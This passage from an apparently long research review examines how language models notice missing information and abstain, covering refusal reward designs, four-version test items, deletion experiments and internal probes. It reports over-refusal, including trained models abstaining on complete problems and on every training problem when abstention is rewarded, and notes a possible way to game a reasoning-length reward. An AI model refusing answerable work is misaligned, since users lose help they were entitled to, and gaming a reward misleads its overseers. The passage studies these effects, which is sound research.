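Refusing pays when u > (1 − u)p, which rearranges to

u > p/(1 + p)

For a problem the model solves half the time, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering once the probability of a missing premise exceeds 33%. For a problem it solves one time in ten, the threshold drops to 9%.

The share of unanswerable problems in training also matters. If a model couldn't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, u would equal that share. At a share of 10%, the model would do best to refuse every problem it solves less than 11% of the time. At 30%, that threshold rises to 43%, and at 50% the model should refuse everything. The trained models did not refuse everything, so they must have learned to tell many of the problems apart. But when half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about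 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of false refusals on hard problems. If a model refuses 100 problems that it would have solved one time in ten, it loses only 10 right answers. On one set of olympiad problems, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 25% to 23%, but many of its wrong answers could have become refusals without affecting that figure.

Gu and colleagues reduce this problem by deducting a point for refusing a complete problem. The expected reward for refusing is then u − (1 − u), or 2u − 1, while the reward for answering stays the same. Refusing pays when

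u > (1 + p)/(2 + p)

| Chance of solving the problem if complete | Refuse above this probability of a gap, no penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | 66% |
| 50% | 33% | 60% |
| 10% | 9% | 52% |

With the penalty, refusing can bring more reward than answering only when the problem is more likely than not to have a gap, however hard it is. This encourages the model to attempt hard but complete problems. It also means that a model that estimates a 40% chance that a patient's weight is missing should still calculate a dose to maximize its reward, because there is no penalty for answering an incomplete problem. A developer who considers that mistake more serious would have to add one.

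### Noticing a gap and acting on it

A model can fail on an incomplete problem by not noticing that information is missing, or by noticing and answering anyway. Gu and colleagues measure the two failures separately. A language model reads the whole response, including the reasoning, and judges whether the tested model recognized that information was missing. A second check classifies the final reply as an abstention or an answer. On samples of 300 responses, these judgments agreed with human labels about 96% of the time.

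Before training, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected the gap in 52.9% of incomplete problems but abstained on only 21.1%. The researchers then trained it on complete and incomplete problems, mostly mathematical, with the reward just described, and abstention rose to 63.6%. They give two figures for how often the trained model detected the gap: 77.8% in their introduction to the problem and 69.4% in their main results. The model therefore still detected a gap and answered anyway in 14% or 6% of cases, depending on which figure is right. For a second model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, this happened in 12% of cases.

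The proposed remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model decide whether a problem is answerable before trying to solve it. The model starts each response by listing the given information and what it has to find, checks whether the information is enough, and writes "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE". In one problem, it has to find how many slices of pizza are left after Jenny gives a third of the pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices herself. The model notes that the number of slices in the whole pizza is missing, writes "UNANSWERABLE", and must then stop reasoning and explain what is missing.

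The model first learns this format by imitating 1,091 responses written by GPT-5.2. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward that adds up four parts:

- Format: 1 point if the block has the right form and the model then stops or continues as its conclusion requires.
- Consistency: 1 point if the final reply matches the conclusion.
- Task: 1 point for abstaining on an incomplete problem or solving a complete one, −1 for abstaining on a complete problem, and 0 for a wrong answer or for answering an incomplete problem. This part counts only if the response earned both of the points above.
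- Length: between −0.1 and 0.1 points, for failed responses only. If the model answered an incomplete problem, a shorter response scores higher. If it failed to solve a complete problem, a longer one does.

A response gets the first two points for following the format and its own conclusion, whether it answers or abstains, so those points don't affect when refusing gets more reward than answering. The length reward is too small to make much difference.

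The table shows the results on incomplete and complete problems. Some test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and others came from AbstentionBench, including its medical questions. The prompted version had no further training, only an instruction to check first for missing information.

| Model and method | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Abstained on complete problems |
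|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, prompted | 56.5% | 52.7% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek, ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3, prompted | 72.8% | 65.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3, ordinary reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 5.3% |

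With Judge-Then-Solve, both models abstained almost every time they detected a missing premise, partly because the reward requires the final reply to match the written conclusion. Their detection rates are more informative. DeepSeek's improved a great deal, but Qwen3 detected no more missing premises than when it was only prompted to look for them, and it still missed more than a quarter.

Prompting alone raised abstention in both models as much as ordinary reinforcement learning did, roughly tripling it.

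Judge-Then-Solve also caused more unnecessary refusals than the other methods. After the imitation stage, Qwen3 abstained on 23% of complete problems. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for wrongful refusal, but no length reward, cut this to 4%. DeepSeek's rate fell from 11% to 6%.

The method also made responses much shorter, with Qwen3's average response to an incomplete problem falling from about 2,800 tokens to 343. Gu and colleagues report that average entropy per token, across all the incomplete problems, was 0.63 nats with Judge-Then-Solve (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 0.36 for the original model. They interpret this as greater awareness of uncertainty. But the rise may partly reflect a change in the kind of text, from long calculations, in which many tokens are easy to predict, to short discussions of what is missing. Average entropy is also a poor guide to whether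 a model will abstain, since ordinary reinforcement learning tripled abstention but raised entropy only to 0.39.

Training on incomplete problems didn't seem to make the models worse at hard maths. On 450 hard problems, the share that the ordinarily trained Qwen3 solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 86.4% to 86.9%, and DeepSeek's rose from 76.7% to 77.8%. The models could still have refused more often, because a problem counted as solved even if the model refused to answer it in the other seven attempts.

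### Rewarding abstention on hard problems

Other researchers reward abstention without labeling any problem as incomplete. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 point for success, 0 for an error and c points for a safe fallback, where c is between 0 and 1. On maths problems, the fallback is "I don't know".

An answer succeeds with probability (1 − u)p, so the expected reward favors abstaining when

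(1 − u)p < c

Like the labels in refusal tuning, this reward does not distinguish difficulty from missing information. The model has the same chance of success on a complete problem that it solves one time in ten as on an easy problem that is 90% likely to lack a premise.

Training directly on this reward often fails. The researchers first tried it on a small network in a maze, which could head for a hard-to-reach goal or go to a safe square nearby. With c = 0.4, two standard algorithms soon trained the network to go to the safe square every time. With c = 0.1, it stopped using the safe square, and only values around 0.2 gave a mixture of the two. A language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, also learned to abstain on every training problem when c was 0.4.

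When the model's success rate is below c, the reward for abstaining, abstaining earns more on average than trying. Once the model abstains nearly every time, it can't easily recover. The expected reward is p_S + c · p_F, where p_S is the probability of success and p_F is the probability of abstaining. Arora and colleagues prove that as p_F approaches 1, the gradient of the expected reward is at most a constant times 1 − p_F. If the model abstains 99.9% of the time, the updates that could make it try again are close to zero.

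Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximizes

(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E)

The first term rewards success, and the second rewards avoiding errors. The gradient of log p_S is the gradient of p_S divided by p_S, so the signal from a success doesn't fade as successes become rare. In practice, the algorithm samples a group of responses to each problem and divides the weight for success among those that succeed, so a single success gets about as much weight as ten would get in total.

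The new objective keeps the same threshold but applies it less abruptly. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p whenever it tries, and it tries a fraction a of the time. Then p_S = ap and p_E = a(1 − p), and the objective is highest at

a = (1 − c)/(1 − p)

or at a = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The model should therefore always try when p is at least c. When p is lower, it should still try sometimes. With c = 0.8 and p = 0.1, for example, it should try 22% of the time, which gives it a chance to find solutions it can learn from.

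The researchers trained one model on five values of c at once, each with its own sentence in the prompt. They told the model to be very optimistic and always attempt an answer when c = 0, and to be quite careful and avoid guessing when c = 0.8. On problems from AIME, an American maths competition, Qwen3-4B-Base made errors on 8.9% of problems with the careful prompt, compared with 79.1% with the optimistic one. The share of problems it solved was only 3.1 percentage points lower with the careful prompt.

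This training dealt only with difficulty. The model's reasons for abstaining included running short of time, not remembering a suitable theorem and finding a mistake in its own calculation. To see whether the caution carried over to missing information, Arora and colleagues tested the same model on 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench. They measured F1 for abstention, which is high when a model abstains on most of the unanswerable questions and few of the others. The model scored 0.472 with the prompt for c = 0.2 and 0.677 with the prompt for c = 0.8. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a related model without this training, scored 0.590.

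The rise from 0.472 to 0.677 therefore comes from giving a trained model a more cautious prompt, not from training. The higher score is also not much better than that of a model that abstained on every question. Because 44.7% of the 8,220 questions were unanswerable, such a model would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.447, which gives an F1 of 0.62. This comparison is only approximate because the published scores seem to be averages over 20 datasets. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the model also abstains on answerable questions that are too hard for it, which this benchmark counts as mistakes.

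They also compared GracefulRL with a method that trains a model to state its confidence q along with its answer. The reward is

s − (s − q)²

where s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is highest when q equals the probability of being correct, and a system can then withhold answers below a chosen confidence. At equal error rates, GracefulRL solved more problems. The confidence method could also trade accuracy for calibration, and on AIME its accuracy fell after about 400 steps while its calibration score kept improving. Like GracefulRL, it doesn't separate hard problems from incomplete ones.

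### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Reasoning models often detect missing information early but keep reasoning. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared these models with people in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They recruited 126 participants and analyzed the 83 who passed an attention check. For each of six questions, participants judged whether it was answerable, then wrote the answer or explained what was missing. The questions came from AbstentionBench and QuestBench, whose incomplete maths problems each lack one value.

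People did well above chance on both answerable and unanswerable questions, though they recognized answerable ones more reliably. They spent about as long on each kind. The reasoning models abstained less reliably than people, and their reasoning was at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The first sign that a model had detected missing information came within about the first quarter of its reasoning, so most of the rest may have been unnecessary.

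When people wrongly answered an incomplete question, they often relied on their own circumstances. For example, when asked who the prime minister is, they might name their own country's. Models more often made up a typical value for a missing number and calculated with it.

The researchers designed a reward that discourages reasoning after a gap has come to light:

r = 0.5 + 0.5 · acc − 0.5 · (n − k)/n

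Here acc is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. A language model reads the sentences one by one to find k. If the model being trained identifies the gap in sentence 10 and abstains correctly after 40 sentences in total, it earns 0.625 points. If it stops after 12 sentences, it earns 0.92.

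A model could also raise this score by mentioning the gap later, which increases k. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for this and found that total length fell while the first mention stayed in about the same place or came earlier.

They trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and compared the new reward with two simpler ones. One rewarded only accuracy, and the other also deducted points for every token above a minimum length. The table shows averages across the models.

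| Training | Tokens of reasoning, unanswerable | Tokens of reasoning, answerable | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| Accuracy and length penalty | 243 | 275 | −9 points |
| New reward | 591 | 689 | −3 points |

The new reward raised correct abstention by about 15 to 18 percentage points. It also left the models more flexible than the plain length penalty did. When a prompt said that a task was very important, the 4-billion-parameter models trained with the new reward added an average of 354 tokens of reasoning on unanswerable questions, compared with 103 for those trained with the length penalty. People also took longer when a question was worth more points.

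However, all three rewards improved abstention, including the one that scored only accuracy, so much of this gain may have come from training on unanswerable questions. The main benefit of rewarding efficiency was therefore shorter reasoning with little loss of accuracy.

The accuracy-only result also offers some evidence that the models learned to tell answerable and unanswerable questions apart. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and the reward had the same form as the one Shi and colleagues used, so a model that couldn't distinguish the two would have earned the most by always abstaining. Instead, accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 2 points. But the training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, and the prompt always included a warning that information might be missing, so the models may have relied partly on cues that would be absent in ordinary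 use.

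## How can a test tell missing information from surface cues?

A model that answers a complete problem but abstains when information is removed may be reacting to the missing information or to a surface cue such as length. A test can separate these explanations by using four versions of each problem instead of two.

### Four versions of each item

Suppose the sprint problem reads: "James runs 3 sprints, 3 times a week. Each sprint is 60 metres long. He rests for 90 seconds after each one. How many metres does he run in a week?" Solving it requires the sprint length. The rest time is redundant, because the answer is 540 metres with or without it.

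| Version | Change to the text | Right response | Explanation that a right response rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | None | 540 | The model abstains on everything, or can't solve the problem |
| Needed fact deleted | Remove the sentence about sprint length | Abstain | The model always answers |
| Redundant fact deleted | Remove the sentence about resting | 540 | The model abstains whenever a sentence or number is gone |
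| Needed fact restated | Remove the sentence about sprint length, but mention elsewhere that James sprints between two trees 60 metres apart | 540 | The model abstains whenever the usual sentence is gone |

The next table uses invented numbers. Two models take the test with 100 items, and the table shows how many times each one abstains.

| Version | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 10 | 10 |
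| Needed fact deleted | 70 | 70 |
| Redundant fact deleted | 12 | 62 |
| Needed fact restated | 14 | 58 |

The first two versions cannot separate the models. In the third, model B abstains almost as often as it does when the deleted fact matters, so it is mostly reacting to the deletion itself. In the fourth, the sprint length is back in the text, but model B still abstains on 58 items. Model A's abstention rate returns almost to its original level in both the third and fourth versions.

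The last two versions detect different faults. A model that abstained on 10, 70, 12 and 65 items would look as good as model A on the first three versions but not on the fourth. It might be abstaining whenever no sentence starts with "Each sprint is".

Let I, N, R and S be the abstention rates on the intact, needed-deleted, redundant-deleted and restated versions. Three differences summarize the results:

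- N − I is the effect of deleting the needed fact, including any effect of the edit itself. It is 60 points for both models.
- N − R shows how much more a model abstains when the deleted fact was needed. It is 58 points for model A and 8 for model B.
- N − S shows how much less it abstains when the needed fact returns in other words. It is 56 points for model A and 12 for model B.

Because all four versions come from the same item, researchers can also compare them item by item, using McNemar's test. Model B's 8-point difference might come from 20 items on which it abstained only when the needed fact was missing and 12 on which it abstained only when the redundant one was missing. If the choice of fact made no difference, each of those 32 items would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. If the difference came instead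 from 8 items that all went the same way, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

A stricter measure is the share of items on which a model responds correctly to all four versions. The totals only give a range for this share. If every answer the models give to a complete version is correct, the share is between 34% and 70% for model A and between 0% and 38% for model B.

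These comparisons work only if the versions match in other ways. If the needed facts were all numbers and the redundant ones were all colors, a model could pass by detecting that a number was missing. The restated version is also longer than the needed-deleted one, but adding a sentence about two trees beside a pond to the shorter version can fix this. A surface-only classifier, like the ones that exposed cues in SQuAD 2.0, should be unable to distinguish complete versions from incomplete ones if no such cues remain. People should check the labels too, because even a carefully written program mislabels some altered problems as unanswerable.

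A model may also fail the restated version because it doesn't understand the new wording. Researchers can test this by telling the model it must answer. If it then outputs 540, it understood the sentence about the trees and abstained for another reason.

### Tests that include a harmless deletion

Some published tests include something like the third version. *RefusalBench* (2025) grades its deletions by severity. A mild one removes a car's color when the question is about its top speed, and the model should still answer. A more serious one removes the word "yesterday" when the question is when a woman left for the airport. Both delete about one word, so the size of the edit gives little clue to whether the model should answer. The second example also shows that labelling can be hard, because the remaining text still includes that she left "after packing her bags", which some readers would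 accept as an answer.

*Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026) describes a similar control for 59 of 64 questions about retrieved passages. Its sham deletion did not clearly change accuracy from that with the intact prompt. However, the 64 questions were unusually clear cases, because the researchers chose ones that models had already answered correctly with the relevant passage and incorrectly without it.

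*SELD* (Lei and Liu, 2026) matches length more closely, using questions that draw on several paragraphs. In one copy of the text, Lei and Liu deleted a sentence that annotators had marked as supporting the answer. In another copy, they deleted a different sentence that was in the same paragraph and had exactly the same number of tokens. In 63–78% of these pairs in their development data, neither deletion changed the model's answer.

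But the rest of the model's output did change. Before writing an answer, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Lei and Liu measured how closely the scores after each deletion correlated with the original ones. Among pairs where the answer stayed the same, deleting the supporting sentence reduced the correlation more than the other deletion did in 82.7% of cases, where 50% is chance. The models' outputs were therefore sensitive to evidence even when removing it didn't change the answer. The method needs the original text for comparison, so it can't help a user who has only the damaged version.

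An unchanged answer is also not necessarily a mistake, because a sentence can support an answer without being needed for it. The same information may appear elsewhere, or the model may have learned it during training. Lei and Liu also tested models on another dataset, which includes contexts officially labeled unanswerable. Given those contexts, the models still correctly answered 18–22% of the questions they had answered correctly with the full context.

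Whether a fact is needed can also depend on what else is in the text. *CUE-R* (2026) measures the effect of removing, replacing or duplicating single pieces of evidence. On questions with two supporting items, removing both did far more harm than removing either one. A fact that seems redundant when removed alone may therefore be needed when another is also missing.

### Linguistics puzzles with one example removed

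In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) tried to work out in advance which deletions matter. They used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. The puzzles have an average of 16 examples in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to infer the rules and translate new phrases. The examples and any extra vocabulary supplied with the questions are supposed to contain everything the solver needs.

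For each example j, they calculated a damage score:

D(j) = the number of questions that need a word found in example j and in no other example

A question "needs" a word if the word appears in the question or its official answer. In 46 puzzles, at least one example had a score above zero, meaning that deleting it removed a word that a question needed. Majmudar and Filatova call these puzzles fragile. The other seven puzzles had no such example.

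They made two damaged versions of each puzzle, one missing a randomly chosen example and the other missing the example with the highest damage score. They told three models to use only the information provided and to write "N/A" if they could not answer a question. The table shows the average percentage of answers that exactly matched the official ones, with abstentions scored as zero. It also shows the number of puzzles on which a model abstained, or gave no output, after a deletion but not before it.

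| Model | Original | Random deletion | Targeted deletion | New abstentions, random | New abstentions, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5% | 40.7% | 40.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 24.1% | 29.3% | 10 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% | 69.7% | 66.2% | 0 | 2 |

The models rarely abstained, and Claude did so about equally often after both kinds of deletion. These similar rates are not clear evidence of model B's pattern, because some of the random deletions were harmful too. Gemini judged 20 of the 53 puzzles with random deletions to be unsolvable.

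Accuracy also fell only slightly, partly because each deletion affects only some of a puzzle's questions and the average includes the unaffected ones. Majmudar and Filatova therefore looked for contradictions in individual puzzles. In 21 of the 53, Gemini judged a damaged version unsolvable but scored at least as well on it as on the original. On the Cherokee puzzle, it scored 70% on the original and 90% on the damaged version.

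There are several possible explanations, and they have different implications for whether the models should have abstained.

One is prior knowledge. With all the examples removed, the models still scored between 15% and 27%. They may have seen the published puzzles in training or may know the languages. Gemini got every question right on the Welsh and Swedish puzzles both before and after the targeted deletion, which is unsurprising because both languages have plenty of text online. In these cases, the models broke the instruction to rely on the examples, but they didn't invent their answers.

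A model can also infer the missing information from what remains. In the Pali puzzle, only one example contains the word *hoti* ("is"), and two of the eight questions need it. Gemini scored 88%, or seven out of eight, both with and without that example, so it must have answered at least one of the two damaged questions correctly. It could have done this without knowing Pali. One of those questions asks for a translation of *rājo gāmassa devo hoti*, and the puzzle supplies the words for "king", "village" and "god". The remaining examples include verbs such as *nisīdati* ("sits down") that end in *-ti* and come last in the sentence, so "The king is the god of the village" is a natural reading. A solver can then use *hoti* to translate "The meaning of the world is god" into Pali for the other question. The damage score misses this route because it only counts whether the missing word appears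 in the other examples, not in the questions.

The deletion may also have removed nothing the puzzle needed. The damage score treats words as indivisible, but in many languages a word that occurs only once is made of a stem and endings that occur elsewhere. The score classed 46 targeted deletions as destructive, but Gemini judged 13 of the resulting puzzles still solvable, Claude judged 18 solvable, and GPT-5.4 judged 23 solvable. Answering those puzzles would be correct if the judges were right.

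Some of the 21 contradictions are also weaker than they seem. One is a puzzle on which Gemini scored zero both times. Each model attempted each version only once, and scores sometimes fell sharply after deletions that Gemini considered harmless, from 100% to 60% in one case. Some of the increases could be accidental too. The few abstentions therefore don't show how often the models failed to notice a real gap.

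### Problems built from a known structure

A program can avoid most of this uncertainty by generating problems whose structure it knows. In Ouyang (2025), in *TreeCut*, every problem starts as a tree. Each node is the price of some food. One price is given directly, and each link between two nodes is an equation connecting their prices. In the paper's example:

- A burger costs $14.
- Three scrambled eggs cost $4 less than two burgers.
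- Three pies cost $12 less than three burgers.
- A BLT sandwich costs $13 less than three scrambled eggs.

The problem is to find the price of a BLT. Two burgers cost $28, and the other facts in the problem imply that three eggs cost $24 and a BLT costs $11. The program makes the problem unanswerable by removing the sentence that links the price of eggs to the price of burgers. That leaves only b = 3e − 13, where b is the price of a BLT and e is the price of an egg. One equation with two unknowns has no single solution, so nobody has to judge whether the missing fact was needed. The prices are also random, so a model can't answer from memory.

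Ouyang compared the intact and cut versions using 100 problems per setting and prompted models to point out when a problem lacked information. The table shows the results by the number of links between the root of the tree and the price in question.

| Links | GPT-4o answered a cut problem | GPT-4o rejected an intact one | o3-mini answered a cut problem | o3-mini rejected an intact one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
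| 2 | 14% | 1% | 42% | 0% |
| 4 | 19% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| 6 | 45% | 3% | 18% | 0% |
| 8 | 61% | 2% | 23% | 0% |

These models are old, but the design is still useful. It let Ouyang move the cut while keeping everything else the same. On problems with eight links, GPT-4o invented an answer more than 60% of the time when the cut was near the middle of the path and less than 50% of the time when it was close to either end. Every cut removes one sentence of the same kind, so text length cannot explain this difference.

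The program could use the same tree to make the other two versions of the test. Deleting the sentence about pies leaves the answer at $11, because the pies are not on the path to the BLT. For the restated version, the program could replace the sentence about eggs with the statement that two burgers cost $4 more than three scrambled eggs.

When a problem's structure is known, a test can also check whether a model identifies the missing fact. The burger problem can be solved with the price of an egg but not with the price of a pie. A program could supply the fact named in the model's response and check whether the answer is then determined.

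### Removing evidence by degrees

Another check removes evidence gradually and records whether uncertainty rises on average, as it did when van Buuren shortened passages. He measures how much of the uncertainty a passage removes with a resolution ratio,

(H₀ − H) / H₀

where H₀ is the entropy of the model's answers without any passage and H is their entropy with the part provided, and the ratio is set to zero if H is larger. The full passage resolved about 80% of the original uncertainty.

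The average hides large differences between questions. Without the passage, the model consistently gave the same wrong answer on 41 of the 400 questions, so its entropy was about zero when it should have been high. On another 54, it consistently gave the right answer from memory. A smooth rise in the average also doesn't show that the model responded to the loss of the needed fact. Van Buuren shortened passages from the end, and the sentence with the answer disappeared at a different point in each one, so the average would rise smoothly even if entropy jumped at that point in every passage. It would also rise smoothly if the model became less certain as texts got shorter. Aligning the results by the point where the needed sentence disappears would distinguish these two cases.

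A model's uncertainty can rise and then fall as an image is blurred. In *SPOT-E*, Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided images into a grid, found the square that most affected the entropy of a model's answer, and blurred it by increasing amounts. Entropy was low when the square was clear and typically peaked when it was partly blurred. When the blur hid the evidence completely, entropy often dropped because the model relied on its usual expectations or on something else in the picture. They illustrate the pattern with examples but don't report how common it is.

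A system that abstains when entropy exceeds a threshold might decline to answer when a number on a chart is hard to read but answer confidently when the number is invisible. A heavier blur can't add information, so a model with well-founded uncertainty would not, on average, become more certain as the blur increased. Testing only the intact and fully blurred images would miss the peak in entropy between them and might suggest that the model had never reacted to the evidence.

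A model's uncertainty sometimes hardly changes when information is removed. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tested a model on multiple-choice questions about videos. Cutting the number of frames from 18 to 6 lowered the model's stated confidence only from 0.83 to 0.80, and the entropy of its choice stayed between 0.28 and 0.32. Confidence was also stable when the model saw only the first or second half of a clip. This suggests overconfidence, although some questions can be answered from six frames or half a clip. Clips known to be missing the decisive moment would provide stronger evidence.

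Information can also be added step by step. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, gave models a series of hints about a secret city, such as that it is in Asia, inland and tropical. After each hint, the model guessed the city and the researchers measured its confidence. They summarized the trend with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in which the later confidence is higher − pairs in which it is lower) / all pairs

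For example, confidences of 20%, 40%, 35% and 70% form six pairs. Five rise and one falls, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. τ is 1 when confidence rises at every step and 0 when there is no overall trend.

The result depended heavily on how confidence was measured. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, τ was −0.07 when the model simply stated a percentage, 0.09 when confidence was the share of repeated guesses that agreed, and 0.69 when it was the model's probability that the hints were enough to make its guess the only correct answer. Asking whether the hints were enough had no such advantage in a game of twenty questions, where τ was 0.39, compared with 0.47 for a percentage stated after step-by-step reasoning.

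A model's confidence might rise just because the conversation gets longer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the latest hint with a placebo, such as "Is this a valid hint?" followed by "Yes". Like deleting a redundant fact, adding a placebo changes the text without changing the information available. Asking whether the information was sufficient distinguished real hints from placebos better than the other measures did.

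### Predicting the effect of a missing input

Researchers can also ask a model whether a missing input would change its answer, then supply the input and check. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested ten models that process text and images this way, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, a model had to name a film's genres from either its plot summary or its poster. It also predicted the answer it would give with both, and judged whether the input it had was sufficient. In another task, it saw three of a car's six camera views and answered a question about the scene.

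The table shows the median across models and inputs.

| Task | Predicted that the answer would change | Answer changed | Called the input insufficient | Share of those claims followed by a change | Share of changes that the model had flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 11.6% | 77.6% | 13.9% |
| Driving scenes | 1.8% | 28.7% | 16.5% | 100% | 58.6% |

Across four tasks, the answers changed more often than the models predicted in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. In the other two, the answers never changed.

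Javadov and colleagues conclude that models are usually right when they call an input insufficient but do so too rarely. The results on driving questions fit that conclusion, but on film genres the models' claims of insufficiency were hardly better than random. The answer changed for about 70% of the film inputs, so a model that called inputs insufficient equally often but at random would be right about 70% of the time, compared with the observed 78%. It would also flag about 12% of the inputs whose answer changed, compared with the observed 14%.

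This test measures whether a model can predict its own behavior, not whether the input is sufficient. In the other two tasks, the text and the image contained the same information, so either one was enough, and the models almost always said so. But on one of these tasks, a maximum-flow problem about networks, adding the second input changed a median of 34% of answers, because the models could not read both formats equally well.

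The wording of the request also affects the predictions. The standard prompt said that repeating the current answer was expected if the missing input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed this remark for two of the models, the median rate of predicted changes on film genres rose from 10% to 32%, still well below the rate at which answers actually changed.

### Adding an "Unknown" option

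How often a model abstains can depend on how the test lets it do so. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* tested three small commercial models on 1,000 logic problems, each with a conclusion that either follows from the premises or contradicts them. Adding "Unknown" to the original choices of "True" and "False" lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. On multiple-choice questions with four answers, adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by only about 1 point.

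Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word ("Triangular" or "Cerulean") changed the rate at which models chose the extra option by at most 6.2 points. The researchers conclude that the extra option itself triggers the abstentions and that models imitate the surface pattern of abstaining instead of expressing real uncertainty.

The models may still have been uncertain when they chose the random words. One model wrote that it could not determine the answer and would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Because the other options were "True" and "False", an uncertain model could reasonably interpret the third as "neither". The experiment shows that the third option's label matters little, but not why the models chose that option.

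To test whether they could have answered, the researchers took the problems on which the models had abstained and removed the extra option. The models were then right about 66% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. If a model knows the answer to a share α of these problems and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

α + (1 − α)/2

Setting this to 0.66 gives α = 0.32. The models would then have known about a third of the answers they withheld and guessed the rest, so most of the abstentions could reflect real doubt. The researchers make the same calculation, which assumes that each answer is either known or a coin toss. But a model that was about 66% sure of every answer would produce the same result. With one point for a right answer and none for abstaining, that model would score higher on average by abstaining if a wrong answer lost more than about two points.

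Abstentions also tended to fall on the harder problems. The published rates imply that, without the extra option, the models were right on about 66% of the problems they had abstained on and 86% of the rest. GPT-5.4 nano, which abstained the most, chose "Unknown" 69% of the time on one of the two logic datasets. When it had to answer the problems it had abstained on, it was right 52.5% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. In other combinations of model and dataset, accuracy on the withheld answers was as high as 83%, which suggests that the models could solve about two thirds of those problems without guessing. The researchers' explanation fits those cases much better.

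All 1,000 problems could be answered from their premises, but when asked why they had abstained, the models attributed at least 94.6% of their abstentions to the problem being unanswerable. They also responded to real gaps, choosing "Unknown" on 85.1% of 600 other problems from the same datasets whose premises do not settle the conclusion.

Those 600 problems are not altered copies of the first 1,000, so the difference between 34.5% and 85.1% could partly reflect how the two groups are written. The four-version test would remove that doubt by deleting a premise the proof uses from one copy of a problem and a premise it doesn't use from another. An extra option might raise abstention on every version, but if every version uses the same prompt, N − R would still measure how much of the abstention depends on the needed premise.

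## Do models represent missing information internally?

A model that answers an incomplete problem may still have detected the gap. Its reply doesn't show this, but its internal activations might. A language model represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers) and updates that vector in each of its layers. To find out whether the vectors for answerable and unanswerable inputs differ, researchers train a probe:

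1. Give the model several hundred inputs labelled answerable or unanswerable, and record the vector h at one layer and position, such as the last token before the reply.
2. Find weights w and a constant b for which P(unanswerable) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) fits the labels well. The model itself doesn't change.
3. Test the probe on new inputs.

Probes are usually this simple because a more powerful classifier might learn the task itself instead of reading what the vector encodes, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains.

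The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random unanswerable input gets a higher score than a random answerable one. Suppose three unanswerable inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two answerable ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The probe scores the unanswerable input higher in five of the six pairs, so its AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score answerable inputs higher. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a probe can have a high AUROC on a new dataset even if all its scores fall on the same side of a fixed threshold.

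A high AUROC shows that the vectors contain information that correlates with the label. This information might be a surface cue, since the vectors also encode the wording and length of the input. The model also might not use that information when it writes a reply.

### Reasoning models that answer anyway

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) trained probes on three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters. For each dataset, they used 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions about passages. The probes could separate the two kinds of question even when the model had tried to answer both, and a probe trained on one dataset also worked on others.

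The models could also express more doubt than they did by default. When the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable, the F1 score of the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 for identifying unanswerable questions rose from 37 to 92 on SQuAD 2.0 and from 6 to 86 on Natural Questions. About 69% of the test questions from Natural Questions were unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would have scored 82 on them, only four points lower. On SQuAD 2.0, it would have scored 67.

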